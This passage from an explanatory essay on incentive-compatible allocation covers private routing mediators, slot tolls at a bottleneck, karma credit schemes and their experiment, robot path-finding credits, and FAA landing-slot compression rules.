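P(result in B if the driver reports s) ≤ e^ε × P(result in B if the driver reports s′) + δ.

The numbers ε and δ are small. If ε is 0.01 and δ is zero, a false report can raise the probability of a result from 50 percent to at most about 50.5 percent.

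### Why honesty is then nearly best

Suppose the mediator satisfies joint differential privacy and its suggested routes are close to an equilibrium. Let K be the most that any trip can cost, including tolls. The proof compares an honest driver who follows the suggested route with one who lies and then takes whatever route is best.

1. If everyone is honest, no driver can save more than a small amount h by leaving the suggested route.
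2. If one driver lies, the probabilities of the tolls and of the others' routes barely change. The average cost of the liar's best route is therefore at most K × (2ε + δ) lower than the average cost of the best route after an honest report.
3. The lie and the change of route together save at most the sum of these two amounts.
4. The mediator may fail to find a near-equilibrium. If this happens with probability β, it adds at most K × β.

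The total gain is therefore at most

h + K × (2ε + δ + β).

For example, if no trip can cost more than 60 minutes, h is 1 minute, ε is 0.01, and δ and β are negligible, lying saves at most 1 + 60 × 0.02 = 2.2 minutes on average.

Both properties are necessary. A mediator that gave every driver the route that would be fastest on empty roads would be perfectly private, because no report would affect anyone else's route. But drivers would leave those routes once they became crowded. The beach rule always picks an equilibrium, but a single report can change which equilibrium it picks.

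The guarantee assumes that the other drivers report truthfully and follow their routes. It holds whatever trips those drivers are making, so a driver doesn't need to estimate which trips are likely. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) applies the same argument to games in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and a summary of everyone's actions.

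### How the mediator calculates routes and tolls

All the calculations take place before anyone sets off.

1. The mediator finds routes with nearly the lowest average delay. It starts from arbitrary routes and improves them in small steps, with some randomness to hide the influence of individual reports.
2. It counts the vehicles these routes put on each road and adds random noise to each count.
3. It sets each road's toll with the marginal-cost formula, using the noisy count.
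4. It gives a new route to any driver who could still save more than a certain amount by switching. There are few such drivers, so moving them barely affects the rest.

The noise limits how much anyone can learn or change through a single report, but it also makes the tolls less accurate. With ten roads and an ε of 0.1 for the second step, the average error in each count is 100 vehicles. That would be serious on a road with 500 vehicles but not on one with 50,000.

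The first and last steps also satisfy joint differential privacy, because the mediator could safely publish the noisy information it uses, and each driver could work out their own route from only that information and their own trip.

### How large the population has to be

Rogers and colleagues consider n drivers on a network of m roads. They measure delay in units chosen so that no road's delay exceeds n, and assume that one more vehicle adds at most a fixed number of units. The two-road example fits these assumptions if one unit is 3.6 seconds, the delay that each of the 1,000 vehicles adds.

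Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, a driver can gain at most m^(3/2) × n^(4/5) by misbehaving, and the average delay exceeds the minimum by at most m × n^(4/5). Both limits grow with the number of drivers, n, but more slowly than the longest possible delay, which is also n. As fractions of that delay, the limits are m^(3/2)/n^(1/5) and m/n^(1/5), and these fractions halve when there are 32 times as many drivers. If the network stays the same and every extra vehicle adds at least some fixed delay, the minimum average delay grows in proportion to n, so the percentage by which the mediator's average delay exceeds it shrinks toward zero.

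These limits are of little use for actual cities. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the limit on a driver's gain with ten roads and a million drivers is about twice the longest possible delay on a road. With 1,000 roads, the limit falls below that delay only if there are more than 10²² drivers. The true gain may be far smaller, but Rogers and colleagues don't test the mediator on traffic data.

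In *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) get a better limit on the gain with a mediator that uses no tolls. The mediator simulates drivers who keep switching to better routes based on noisy vehicle counts. In a large population, many others have to move before a driver who has just switched can gain much by switching again. Each simulated driver therefore switches only a few times, and the mediator needs less noise to hide any one driver's influence. The gain is at most about m^(3/4)/n^(1/4) of the longest delay on a road, again apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

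However, this mediator only guides drivers to an equilibrium in which each chooses selfishly. In the two-road example, that equilibrium puts nearly everyone on the second road. Tolls allow Rogers and colleagues to aim for the lowest average delay.

Their mediator still can't give priority to drivers in a hurry, because it assumes that everyone has the same delay cost. Suppose it assumes that each driver on the two roads loses 20 dollars per hour of delay, when half lose 30 and half lose 10. It suggests the second road to a random half of the drivers and sets a toll of about 10 dollars. The toll alone sorts the two kinds of driver, so they reach the best assignment by ignoring the suggestions and responding to the toll.

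### Booking a time slot at a bottleneck

The slot scheme of Sakai and Kawase, whose vehicles differ only in their preferred arrival time, works as follows.

1. The operator divides the day into slots of equal width, such as 12 minutes.
2. Each vehicle picks a slot. An honest vehicle picks the one that contains its preferred time.
3. The operator treats every vehicle as if it wanted the midpoint of its slot. It then finds the schedule with the lowest total cost of being early or late, given how many vehicles can pass per minute. Vehicles that picked earlier slots go first.
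4. Vehicles that picked the same slot pass one after another, in random order.
5. Each vehicle pays the toll for the time at which it passes.

The toll at each moment is the *shadow price* of capacity, which is how much the total cost would fall if one more vehicle could pass at that moment. While the vehicles from one slot are passing,

toll = constant for that slot − cost of passing at that moment for a vehicle that wants the slot's midpoint.

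A vehicle that wants to pass at exactly the midpoint is therefore indifferent among all the passage times for its slot. The toll is zero at the start and end of the schedule and never jumps in between.

For example, suppose 720 vehicles have preferred times spread evenly from 6:00 to 12:00, and 1.5 vehicles can pass per minute. The schedule then has to run for eight hours, from 5:00 to 13:00. Being 10 minutes early or late costs a vehicle 10 cents, and the cost rises with the square of the time, so 30 minutes costs 90 cents. Each 12-minute slot attracts 24 vehicles, which take 16 minutes to pass. A vehicle that wants to arrive at 10:30 has these options, among others:

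| Slot reported | Passes between | Average cost of being early or late | Average toll | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24–10:36 (honest) | 10:52 and 11:08 | $0.92 | $10.83 | $11.75 |
| 10:12–10:24 | 10:36 and 10:52 | $0.22 | $11.72 | $11.94 |
| 10:00–10:12 | 10:20 and 10:36 | $0.03 | $12.49 | $12.52 |

The vehicle can pass closer to 10:30 by claiming an earlier slot, but the toll rises by more than the better time is worth. The tolls are high because an extra vehicle near the middle of the schedule pushes many others further from their preferred times. The operator can return the toll revenue in equal shares, as on the two roads.

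### Why narrower slots help so much

In this example, no vehicle gains by lying. Vehicles can gain slightly when some slots are more popular than others, or when being late costs more than being early. Sakai and Kawase prove that, under certain conditions, the largest possible gain is at most a constant times the square of the slot width. Halving the width therefore cuts this limit to a quarter.

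The gain from misreporting is limited by the product of two quantities that both shrink with the slot width. The first is how much a vehicle can save for each minute its passage time moves. This saving is zero if the vehicle prefers the exact midpoint of its slot, and otherwise it is at most proportional to the distance between the midpoint and the preferred time, which can't exceed half the slot width. The second is how far the passage time moves when the vehicle claims a neighbouring slot. The full proof also shows that claiming a slot much further away doesn't help.

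The efficiency loss shrinks in the same way. It arises because the operator can't tell which vehicle in a slot wants to arrive first. With costs like those in the example, putting two vehicles in the wrong order costs an amount proportional to

difference between their preferred times × difference between their passage times.

Halving the slot width halves both differences. In the example, the random order within 12-minute slots adds about 3.2 cents to an average cost of $1.20 per vehicle. With 6-minute slots, it adds 0.8 cents.

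Sakai and Kawase's main numerical case has the same number of vehicles and the same capacity, but preferred times are most common in the middle of the six hours, and being late costs twice as much as being early by the same amount. The efficiency loss compared with a schedule based on exact preferred times is 0.25 percent with 6-minute slots, 1.5 percent with 15-minute slots and 6.1 percent with 30-minute slots.

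The largest gain from lying stays below 1 percent of a vehicle's average total cost for slots of up to 15 minutes, and below 0.1 percent for slots of up to 6 minutes. That total includes the toll, which lowers the percentages. As a share of only the average cost of being early or late, the gain with 15-minute slots is still roughly 0.6 percent. If every vehicle lies whenever lying lowers its cost, fewer than 4 percent do so, and the efficiency loss still falls with the square of the slot width as slots get narrower.

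These results go beyond what the theorem on lying guarantees. The theorem requires, among other things, that vehicles never want to arrive at more than twice the rate at which they can pass. In the main case, demand peaks at about 2.7 times the rate at which vehicles can pass, but the gain from lying still fell roughly with the square of the slot width. The same happened with other patterns of preferred times, and when being late cost five times as much as being early. The theorem on efficiency doesn't need the limit on arrival rates.

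### Why lying always pays without the toll

Without the toll, the vehicle whose preferred arrival time is 10:30 would face only the costs of being early or late. Claiming the slot from 10:00 to 10:12 would cut its average cost from 92 cents to 3 cents.

Narrower slots don't help, even if they are only seconds wide. The schedule stretches six hours of preferred times over eight, so honest vehicles pass a third further from the middle of the schedule than they want to. The middle is at 9:00, and the vehicle wants to pass at 10:30 but passes at 11:00 if it reports honestly. By claiming to want 10:07:30, it would pass at almost exactly 10:30 and save about 90 cents.

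In general, when the vehicles from a slot of width w take W minutes to pass, an honest vehicle that wants to arrive x minutes after the middle of the schedule passes about

(W/w − 1) × x

minutes late. Here, W/w is 16/12, so the vehicle is a third of 90 minutes late. Narrower slots reduce W and w in the same proportion, which leaves the delay unchanged.

The incentive to lie grows quickly with congestion. When Sakai and Kawase increased the number of vehicles from 1.11 to 1.67 times what the bottleneck could serve in the six hours, the guaranteed minimum gain from lying when there was no toll rose about 36-fold.

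### Fleets, quiet hours and unequal delay costs

Both schemes rely on each agent being small. In the slot scheme, one vehicle's influence on the schedule and tolls is roughly proportional to 1/n, and it was negligible in simulations with 10 to 60 vehicles per slot. But a company that owns 200 of the 720 vehicles could shift the tolls by coordinating its reports, and an airline at its main airport might have an even larger share.

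The mediator's guarantee also weakens when one company controls many vehicles. If ε is 0.01, one false report can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 1.01. A company with 100 vehicles can submit 100 false reports, which together could multiply that probability by up to about 2.7, so the limit on its gain from misreporting is too loose to be useful.

The slot scheme covers only one bottleneck, and the analysis assumes that the bottleneck runs at full capacity throughout the schedule. The proofs therefore don't cover the many airports and roads that have both busy and quiet periods in a day. Vehicles that travel in quiet periods would have little reason to lie, since they could have the time they ask for without a toll. With several bottlenecks in a row, the schedule at one would affect arrivals at the next, and Sakai and Kawase leave that case to future work.

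They also leave out differences in delay cost, which matter more here, because neither scheme asks agents how much delay costs them. Suppose the vehicle that wants to arrive at 10:30 loses three times as much as the others from being early or late. If it reports honestly, its total cost is 2.76 + 10.83 = 13.59 dollars. Claiming the 10:12 to 10:24 slot instead adds 90 cents in tolls but lowers its total to 12.37 dollars. Even with very narrow slots, it could still save about 1.31 dollars by lying.

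A single lie of this kind benefits the group as well as the vehicle, because the extra toll roughly covers the cost that the earlier place imposes on the others. But if many urgent vehicles lied this way, the operator would be calculating the schedule and the tolls from false preferred times. To schedule these vehicles properly, the operator would have to ask for their delay costs as well as their preferred times, and design the tolls so that vehicles do best by reporting both truthfully.

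## Credits instead of money

Tolls and VCG payments give priority to the agents who will pay most for it, and what people will pay depends on their income as well as how urgent their trip is. Suppose A would pay 6 dollars to save a minute at the bottleneck and B would pay 4, but B is poorer, and a dollar matters twice as much to B as to A. Saving a minute is therefore worth as much to B as 8 dollars are to A, but a mechanism that maximises total value in dollars still sends A first.

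Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, argue that such worries have often kept prices out of shared systems. They count 73 years of debate before New York's toll began, with a peak charge of 9 dollars instead of the proposed 15. Critics feared for people who rely on driving into Manhattan. American express lanes were nicknamed "Lexus lanes" even though drivers can avoid them. Resistance alone doesn't prove that the objection is sound, since people also dislike paying for something that used to be free.

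### Refunds and welfare weights

One reply is to give the payment to whoever waits. Suppose A goes first and pays B 5 dollars. A saves a minute worth 6 dollars to A, and B loses a minute worth 4 dollars to B. Each ends up 1 dollar better off than if B had gone first for free, so putting B first is a poor way to help B.

This reply works only if the money reaches the people who wait. New York spends its toll revenue on public transport, which does little for a driver with no usable train. Equal refunds give the same amount to someone who gave way on an important morning and someone who was in no hurry. And if B needs to get to a job interview but has no cash that day, a refund at the end of the month comes too late.

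Another reply is to keep the payments but weight the reports. If the operator counts each dollar that B reports as two, B's 4 dollars become 8 and B goes first. B then pays 3 dollars, the lowest report that would have matched A's 6 after doubling. Both agents still do best by reporting truthfully, as long as the weights don't depend on their reports. But the operator has to know how much a dollar matters to each agent. Income is only a rough guide to this, and a rich driver could register the car in a poorer relative's name.

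### Priority without money or repetition

An operator that stops charging money can no longer find out much about who is in a hurry, because drivers can again exaggerate without paying for it. Aanund Hylland proved a general result of this kind in 1980. He showed that when agents may value three or more outcomes in any way, a strategyproof rule must be a *random dictatorship* if it never picks an outcome when another would help someone and hurt nobody. Such a rule draws an agent at random and picks that agent's favourite outcome, with further draws to break ties. Filling a priority lane with randomly chosen drivers is an example. The lane carries as many cars as it can, but their drivers may not be the ones in the greatest hurry.

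The operator can still use other private information. In Serafino and colleagues' model, where drivers report their destinations, a *serial dictatorship* is strategyproof. The operator puts the drivers in a fixed order and gives each in turn the shortest route that still has room. A driver can't affect what earlier drivers got, so reporting a false destination never shortens the trip.

Letting drivers choose in turn can add unnecessary distance. Suppose drivers A and B both want a road that has room for only one of them and would give either a 4-kilometre trip. Without it, A has to drive 5 kilometres and B has to drive 12. If A chooses first, they drive 4 + 12 = 16 kilometres in total. If B chooses first, they drive 5 + 4 = 9. A random order averages 12.5 kilometres.

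With n drivers, a fixed order can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 times the minimum distance, or 1,023 times for ten drivers, even if detours always have plenty of room. A random order lowers the limit to n times the minimum on average. No strategyproof rule, even a random one, can guarantee less than 1.1 times the minimum. Both serial dictatorships did well in tests on networks built from real road data, so the worst cases may be rare.

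An operator that wants to favour urgent agents can check their claims. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers*, Chen and Li (2026) study a queue in which people and places both arrive at random. Each person claims a level of need, which the operator can verify at a cost. Chen and Li find the best rule for this queue under their assumptions.

1. The operator admits people whose claims exceed a threshold, which rises as the queue grows.
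2. Once the queue is long enough, a newcomer with a higher claim replaces the person with the lowest.
3. When a place becomes free, the operator offers it to the person with the highest claim and checks that claim. Someone who lied gets nothing.

Exaggerating isn't worthwhile because the operator checks every claim just before granting it. Checking earlier would waste effort on people who might later lose their place in the queue.

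Chen and Li have public housing and research grants in mind, and the people in their model lose nothing by waiting. On the road, verification would work for a few documented needs, such as a hospital appointment or a flight, but not for ordinary trips.

Delay can replace a toll. Saltan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Non-monetary Intersection Control Mechanisms for Efficient Selfish Routing*, consider junctions that let automated vehicles through roughly in the order of their requests. A planner shifts the recorded request times of vehicles on certain routes, which makes those routes slower or faster and leads drivers to switch. Drivers don't have to report how urgent their trips are.

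In a simulation of the Sioux Falls network, drivers who chose their routes freely spent 8.04 million minutes travelling, compared with a minimum of 7.75 million. Delays of up to two minutes per junction closed 68 percent of this gap, and delays of up to 30 seconds closed 40 percent. Because the gap was small, the savings were only about 2.5 and 1.4 percent of total travel time.

An operator can refund a toll but not lost time, so delays work best as a deterrent. In one small network that Saltan and colleagues studied, the planner slowed a harmful shortcut and drivers stopped using it, so nobody experienced the delay. In the two-road example, delays alone would achieve nothing. To keep half the drivers off the second road, the operator would have to delay everyone on it by half an hour, and every trip would again take an hour.

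### Making priority today cost priority tomorrow

An operator that serves the same agents repeatedly can give them credits instead of charging money. Suppose drivers use a highway on two days, and its priority lanes have room for half of them. Each day, a random half of the drivers are in a hurry. Using the lanes is worth 5 to a driver in a hurry and 1 to any other. Every driver gets one token, good for entry on one of the two days.

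On the first day, a driver who isn't in a hurry does better to keep the token, which will be worth 3 on average the next day. Drivers in a hurry spend theirs, so the lanes carry exactly the drivers who are in a hurry. On the second day, everyone who still has a token spends it, because it will be worthless afterwards. The average benefit per driver is 2.5 on the first day and 1.5 on the second, or 4 in total. Random access would give 3, and an operator that knew who was in a hurry could achieve 5.

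In this example, honesty on the first day is best whatever the others do. At worst, nobody else spends a token that day and everyone tries to enter on the second, when only half can get in. The saved token is then worth 1.5 on average, more than the 1 that a driver with time to spare could get by spending it on the first day. Elokda and colleagues show that this holds whenever priority is worth more than three times as much on an urgent trip as on an ordinary one.

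Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that the idea works almost perfectly over many days. Each agent may claim each level of urgency only as often as that level is expected to occur, and honest claims are then close to an equilibrium. But the operator has to know how often each agent is in a hurry, and the scheme can't run indefinitely.

*Karma* needs neither. It consists of credits that agents can't buy or sell.

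1. Every agent starts with the same balance.
2. When agents compete for priority, each bids some of its credits.
3. The highest bidders go first and pay. Depending on the version, they pay their own bids, the lowest winning bid or the highest losing bid.
4. The operator divides the payments equally among all agents.

The total number of credits stays the same, so the scheme can run indefinitely. An agent gains credits for later use when it yields and has fewer left after it goes first.

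Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* with three cars that meet in pairs at a junction. The winner gives up the 6 credits it bid, and each car in the pair then receives 3.

| Encounter | Car in a hurry | Other car | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple has 9, bids 6 | Blue has 9, bids 2 | Purple 6, blue 12 |
| 2 | Blue has 12, bids 6 | Orange has 9, bids 3 | Blue 9, orange 12 |
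| 3 | Orange has 12, bids 6 | Purple has 6, bids 1 | Orange 9, purple 9 |

Each car has gone first once when it was in a hurry and waited once when it wasn't, and all three are back at 9 credits. If waiting has a delay cost of 5 for a car in a hurry and 1 otherwise, each car's total delay cost is 1. If coin tosses had decided who went first, it would have been 3 on average.

Blue could have won the first encounter by bidding 7. It would have avoided a wait that hardly mattered, but its balance would have fallen to 5.5 instead of rising to 12. It could still have beaten orange's bid of 3 in the next encounter, but after a few more such wins it would have had no credits left for an urgent trip.

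### What a bid reveals

Karma isn't strategyproof, and a bid isn't a truthful report of delay cost. Credits buy nothing outside the scheme, so a bid of 6 doesn't stand for any particular sum of money. Agents have to learn what a credit is worth to them. Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *To Spend or to Gain*, propose a simple way to do this. An agent bids

urgency × time saved / m,

or its whole balance if that is less. The number m is the agent's current estimate of what a credit is worth. After each round, it sets

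new m = old m + step × (credits paid − credits received).

An agent that spends faster than it earns therefore starts to bid less, and one that is building up credits starts to bid more.

Suppose one driver's urgency varies between 1 and 5 and another's between 10 and 50, with the same pattern over time. Each driver settles on the m that balances spending with income. The second driver's m is ten times as high, so both make the same bids. A high bid therefore shows that a trip is urgent compared with the same driver's other trips, but not compared with other drivers' trips.

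Bids reflect even this relative urgency only approximately. Even if winners pay only the highest losing bid, a loser can gain by raising the price, as with equal refunds of VCG payments. Suppose A and B are the only agents. If A bids 6 and B bids 3, A pays 3 and each gets 1.5 back. If B bids 5 instead, B still loses but gets 2.5 back. In a large population the gain is small, because a loser can raise the price only to the lowest winning bid, which is usually close to the highest losing one.

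Berriaud and colleagues prove that if all agents use the proposed bidding rule, none can gain much on average by switching to another. The result requires a long time horizon, many simultaneous auctions in which any two agents rarely meet, and some technical conditions. It is weaker than strategyproofness because it depends on how the other agents bid.

### A product of benefits instead of a sum

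If bids can't be compared between agents, karma can't be expected to minimize total delay cost. Elokda and colleagues (2025) identify what it can maximize instead. They define a *karma equilibrium*, in which the number of credits needed to win stays steady and three conditions hold.

- Each agent uses its credits on the trips that bring it the greatest long-run benefit.
- At the going price, demand for priority matches capacity.
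- Each agent spends as much on average as it gets back.

Their theorem states that, under a condition discussed below, the assignment with the highest long-run *Nash welfare* is a karma equilibrium. When all agents have equal rights, Nash welfare is the product

(u₁ − b₁) × (u₂ − b₂) × … × (uₙ − bₙ),

where uᵢ is agent i's average utility over time and bᵢ is what it would get if nobody had priority. The measure takes its name from John Nash, who used it in 1950 to describe a fair bargain.

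To see how the product differs from a sum, suppose X and Y compete for one priority place a day. X reports that the place is worth 6 on odd days and 2 on even days. Y reports 20 on odd days and 60 on even days.

| Who gets the place | Sum of benefits over two days | Product of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Y on both days | 80 | 0 |
| X on odd days, Y on even days | 66 | 360 |
| Y on odd days, X on even days | 22 | 40 |
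| X on both days | 8 | 0 |

An operator that maximizes the sum of reported values gives Y the place every day. But Y may have multiplied true values of 2 and 6 by ten, and X would then have to inflate its own figures to get anything. Maximizing the product instead removes the incentive to inflate all figures by the same factor, because multiplying all of Y's figures by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the best choice unchanged.

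Elokda and colleagues also compare the two measures for 9,000 commuters on a highway where priority lanes make up a fifth of the capacity. The commuters belong to four groups with the same average urgency. One group always has an urgency of 2, while another has an urgency of 9 on one day in eight. Maximizing the sum never lets the steady group into the priority lanes, because enough other people always have a higher urgency. Maximizing Nash welfare benefits every group. The steady commuters give up some of their share of the most popular departure times and get more of the others.

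But if the reports are true, the product can leave a larger total loss, as when X and Y together get 66 instead of 80. At the bottleneck, if A, B and C have the same delay costs every day, karma gives all three the same average wait. The total cost is then 11 dollars instead of 6, which is no lower than in a random order. Karma could come close to 6 only if these delay costs shifted among the vehicles from day to day.

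Money can exploit differences in the value of time between people, whereas credits mainly exploit differences between one person's trips. Among the Prague taxi riders, the value of time varied more between riders than by time of day. If it also varies more between riders than between one rider's trips, credits would miss much of the possible saving. Someone who thinks the differences between riders mostly reflect wealth will mind this less than someone who thinks they reflect real urgency.

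The theorem's condition holds, for example, when priority is so scarce that agents get it only on their most urgent trips. It can fail if the highest Nash welfare requires giving some agents priority more often than others, because with a single kind of priority to bid for, karma equilibrium gives agents with equal rights the same number of wins in the long run. An agent due fewer wins could get more by behaving as if it were often in a hurry. The model also assumes a very large population, agents who care about the distant future as much as the present, and urgency that doesn't depend on the previous trip.

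### An experiment with 400 people

Real people may not bid as the theory assumes. In a 2024 paper, Elokda and colleagues tested this with 400 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and split into 20 groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired players at random and showed each one their own urgency and credit balance, and they had ten seconds to bid. The higher bidder paid the bid and scored points equal to their urgency, and the group shared the payments. Players with higher scores earned more money.

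The experiment varied the distribution of urgency and the bids allowed. For half the groups, urgency was 5 in half of the rounds and 1 in the rest. For the other groups, it was 9 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest. The average was 3 in both cases. Under each distribution, some groups could bid any whole number of credits up to their balance, while others could bid only half their balance or nothing.

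The benchmark was a random choice of winner. Always choosing the more urgent player would have raised scores by a third in the groups with frequent, moderate urgency and by half in those with rare, high urgency. The actual gains averaged about 5 and 9.5 percent, less than a fifth of what was possible in each case. Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than random, and the other did 0.9 percent worse. The difference between the two urgency patterns was only weakly significant, and groups whose players could bid freely did no better than those whose players could bid only half their credits or nothing.

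Most of the gain went to the higher-scoring players. The top half scored 24 to 32 percent above the random benchmark, depending on the treatment, while the bottom half did about as well as the bottom half would under random choice. Elokda and colleagues also ranked the players and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random choice. Every tenth except the lowest did better with karma. The lowest tenth consisted largely of people who had stopped playing, 23 in total across all players, for whom the software bid zero. The comparison doesn't show that nine out of ten players gained, because a player might have ranked higher under random choice.

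The researchers compared the bids with a *stationary Nash equilibrium*, which consists of a bidding rule and a distribution of credit balances that stays the same from round to round. The rule sets a bid for each urgency and balance, and no player can gain by using another rule while everyone else follows it. Unlike karma equilibrium, this equilibrium allows for players who temporarily run out of credits. In simulations, it achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

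People departed from this rule mainly by bidding too much when their urgency was low, as if they cared little about later rounds. The least successful tenth of players bid about the same whatever their urgency. Players whose bids were off by about one credit on average still achieved almost the full gain, and in most treatments those who were off by three did better than random.

Practice or training seems to help. In an extra session, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37 percent, compared with 13 percent for the online players under the same rules. The students had studied exactly this kind of problem, so ordinary drivers would probably do worse. But an app could place the bids, and drivers would only have to say whether they are in a hurry.

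The study has some limitations. The researchers had planned to measure fairness by how much scores varied, but dropped this measure after registering the study because equally poor results for everyone would count as fair. Because of a software error, the data are also missing some losing bids, though no scores. The players were competing for points, so the experiment can't show whether commuters would accept such a scheme.

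Food banks in the United States already use a similar system, bidding credits called shares for donated food. The system returns the shares spent each day to the food banks in proportion to the number of people they serve. On a typical day, food banks spend only a small part of their shares and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce. This suggests that professional bidders can plan ahead with credits, as airlines or haulage companies would have to.

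### Credits for warehouse robots

*Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues, 2026) applies credits to robots whose planned paths collide. Instead of bidding, each robot calculates how many extra steps a detour would take and adds half its credit balance to that number. The robot with the lower total takes the detour and receives one credit from the other robot for each extra step.

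Suppose robot 1 has 4 credits and faces a detour of 4 steps, while robot 2 has −4 credits and faces a detour of 5. Their totals are 4 + 2 = 6 and 5 − 2 = 3, so robot 2 takes its detour. Although its detour is longer, robot 1 has yielded more in the past. Robot 2's balance then rises to 1 and robot 1's falls to −1.

In simulated warehouses, this rule produced about the same average delivery time as simpler negotiation rules, but individual delivery times were less unequal. Giving the balance more weight in the decision eventually lengthened deliveries, because robots took long detours just to even out their balances.

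The robots in this study cooperate, and the rule would not work unchanged for robots with competing owners. A robot that overstated its detour would yield less often and earn more credits each time it did. Balances also reset to zero whenever a robot picks up a new load, so credits from one delivery don't carry over to the next.

### Steady urgency, newcomers and rare trips

Credits do little for someone who is always in a hurry. A nurse who visits patients all day gets the same share of priority as a driver whose errands are steady but unimportant. The operator can give the nurse a larger share of the redistributed credits, as the food banks' scheme does for food banks that serve more people. But then the operator has to decide who qualifies, and drivers have a reason to lie about whether they do.

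Choosing a starting balance for newcomers is also difficult. If they start with nothing, they have to give way until they have earned some credits, even in an emergency. If they start with the usual balance, a driver who has spent everything can try to register again as someone new. Tying accounts to number plates would make this harder, but a household with two cars could still leave one at home to collect credits and drive it on urgent days.

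Some agents may accumulate credits without meaning to. Suppose most drivers want to travel at nine and a few want to travel at six. Priority at six may take fewer credits than everyone gets back each day, so the early drivers' balances keep growing while everyone else's shrink. Elokda and colleagues point out that there may then be no karma equilibrium. A cap on balances, like the limit of 18 in the experiment, stops the build-up. But a driver at the cap gains no credits by yielding, and so has little reason to avoid bidding on trips that hardly matter.

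The size of balances relative to typical bids matters more than the total supply of credits. If the operator doubles every balance and any cap, agents can double their bids and the same agents will win. But if balances are too small compared with bids, two urgent trips in a row can leave an agent with nothing to bid. For Berriaud and colleagues' learning rule, the starting balance should grow with the number of rounds, but more slowly. Too few credits prevent the rule from adjusting its bids far enough, and too many leave agents with unused credits at the end.

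Credits work worst for agents who rarely come back. A tourist who visits once loses nothing by bidding a whole balance on an unimportant trip, just like the drivers who spent their last token on the second day. If the operator gave visitors no credits, they would always wait, and selling them priority would raise the objection to money again.

People would have more occasions to use their credits if the same balance also covered parking or electricity. Elokda and colleagues prove that combining two separate schemes leaves no agent worse off, as long as the combined scheme has an equilibrium, because each agent could still obtain its old share of both. But the proof covers only the benefits in the model. They warn that if heating and roads shared one balance, some poor households might damage their health by accepting colder homes in exchange for faster trips.

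## Airport landing slots: reporting rules without payments

US airlines have long reported private information to an operator that allocates scarce capacity without money or credits. When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts a *ground delay programme*. It holds flights bound for that airport at their departure airports and gives each one a later landing slot. In *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, Schummer and Vohra (2013) describe an airport that normally handles 60 landings an hour but only 30 in a storm. The FAA then replaces 60 one-minute slots with 30 two-minute slots.

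To use those slots well, the FAA has to know which flights the airlines have cancelled and how early the others can arrive. Until the 1990s, its own rule gave airlines a reason to withhold this information.

### The double penalty

The old rule, known as Grover–Jack, gave priority to the flights that could leave earliest according to the airlines' reports. If an airline reported that a mechanical fault had delayed a flight, the flight lost its place in the order and could be delayed a second time. Airlines called this the double penalty, and according to the FAA, they didn't report such delays.

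Cancellations caused a similar problem. Suppose a storm closes an airport until 9:30, after which one flight can land every ten minutes. Two airlines, North and South, have two flights each. North 1 was due at 9:00, South 1 at 9:05, North 2 at 9:10 and South 2 at 9:15. North then cancels North 1.

| Slot | Old rule, North reports the cancellation | Old rule, North hides it | New rules, North reports it |
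|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | South 1 | North 2 | North 2 |
| 9:40 | North 2 | South 1 | South 1 |
| 9:50 | South 2 | Empty | South 2 |
| 10:00 | Empty | South 2 | Empty |

If North reports the cancellation under the old rule, the other three flights move up and North 2 lands at 9:40. If North says nothing, it gets the slots at 9:30 and 9:50, and can land North 2 at 9:30 and leave the 9:50 slot empty. North 2 then lands ten minutes earlier than if North had reported the cancellation, and both of South's flights land ten minutes later.

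The double penalty appears if North 2 also has a fault and can't arrive before 9:40. If North reports only the cancellation, North 2 lands at 9:40. If North also reports the fault, North 2 drops behind South 2 and lands at 9:50.

### Rationing by schedule and compression

The FAA and the airlines replaced this rule in the 1990s as part of a reform called collaborative decision making. *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making* (Ball, Vossen and Hoffman, 2003) divides the new process into three steps.

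1. *Rationing by schedule.* The FAA hands out the reduced slots in the order of the original schedule, whatever airlines have since reported about delays and cancellations.
2. *Cancellations and substitutions.* Each airline cancels flights if it needs to and rearranges the rest among its own slots.
3. *Compression.* The FAA moves flights up to fill the gaps that remain.

The FAA has used the compression procedure since 1998, typically running it once an hour. It works as follows.

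1. Take the earliest empty slot.
2. If the airline that owns it has a later flight that could use it, move up the first such flight. The airline also keeps the slot that this flight leaves.
3. Otherwise, move up the first later flight of any airline that could use the slot. The two airlines trade slots, so the owner of the empty slot gets the one that this flight leaves.
4. Repeat with the newly emptied slot until no flight can use it, then go on to the next empty slot.

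In the example, North owns the slots at 9:30 and 9:50 whether or not it reports the cancellation. North 2 moves up to 9:30, South 2 moves up to 9:50, and North gets the 10:00 slot in exchange, which it could use for a later flight. North does as well as it did by hiding the cancellation under the old rule, but no usable slot stays empty.

If North 2 can't arrive before 9:40, North has no use for the 9:30 slot. South 1 takes it, and North gets South 1's 9:40 slot in return. North 2 then lands at 9:40 instead of 9:50, so North gains by giving up the 9:30 slot.

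Airlines started to report cancellations earlier. NEXTOR (2000), a US aviation research centre, compared cancellation notices at San Francisco with and without collaborative decision making. Without it, notice came on average 49 minutes after the flight's original departure time, when it was often too late to help anyone. With it, notice came on average 44 minutes before. The comparison covers one airport and doesn't isolate the effect of the new slot rules from that of other parts of the reform.

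Schummer and Vohra cite an estimate that better reassignment of slots saved airlines $65 million a year in 1998 and 1999. The savings are a small part of the billions of dollars that weather delays cost airlines each year, but no slot rule can restore landings that a storm prevents.

### The lies that still pay

Schummer and Vohra prove that an airline can't gain under compression by misreporting when its flights could arrive. If the airline reports a time that is too late, the flight may miss a slot it could have used. Reporting too early a time either changes nothing or gives the flight a slot it can't reach.

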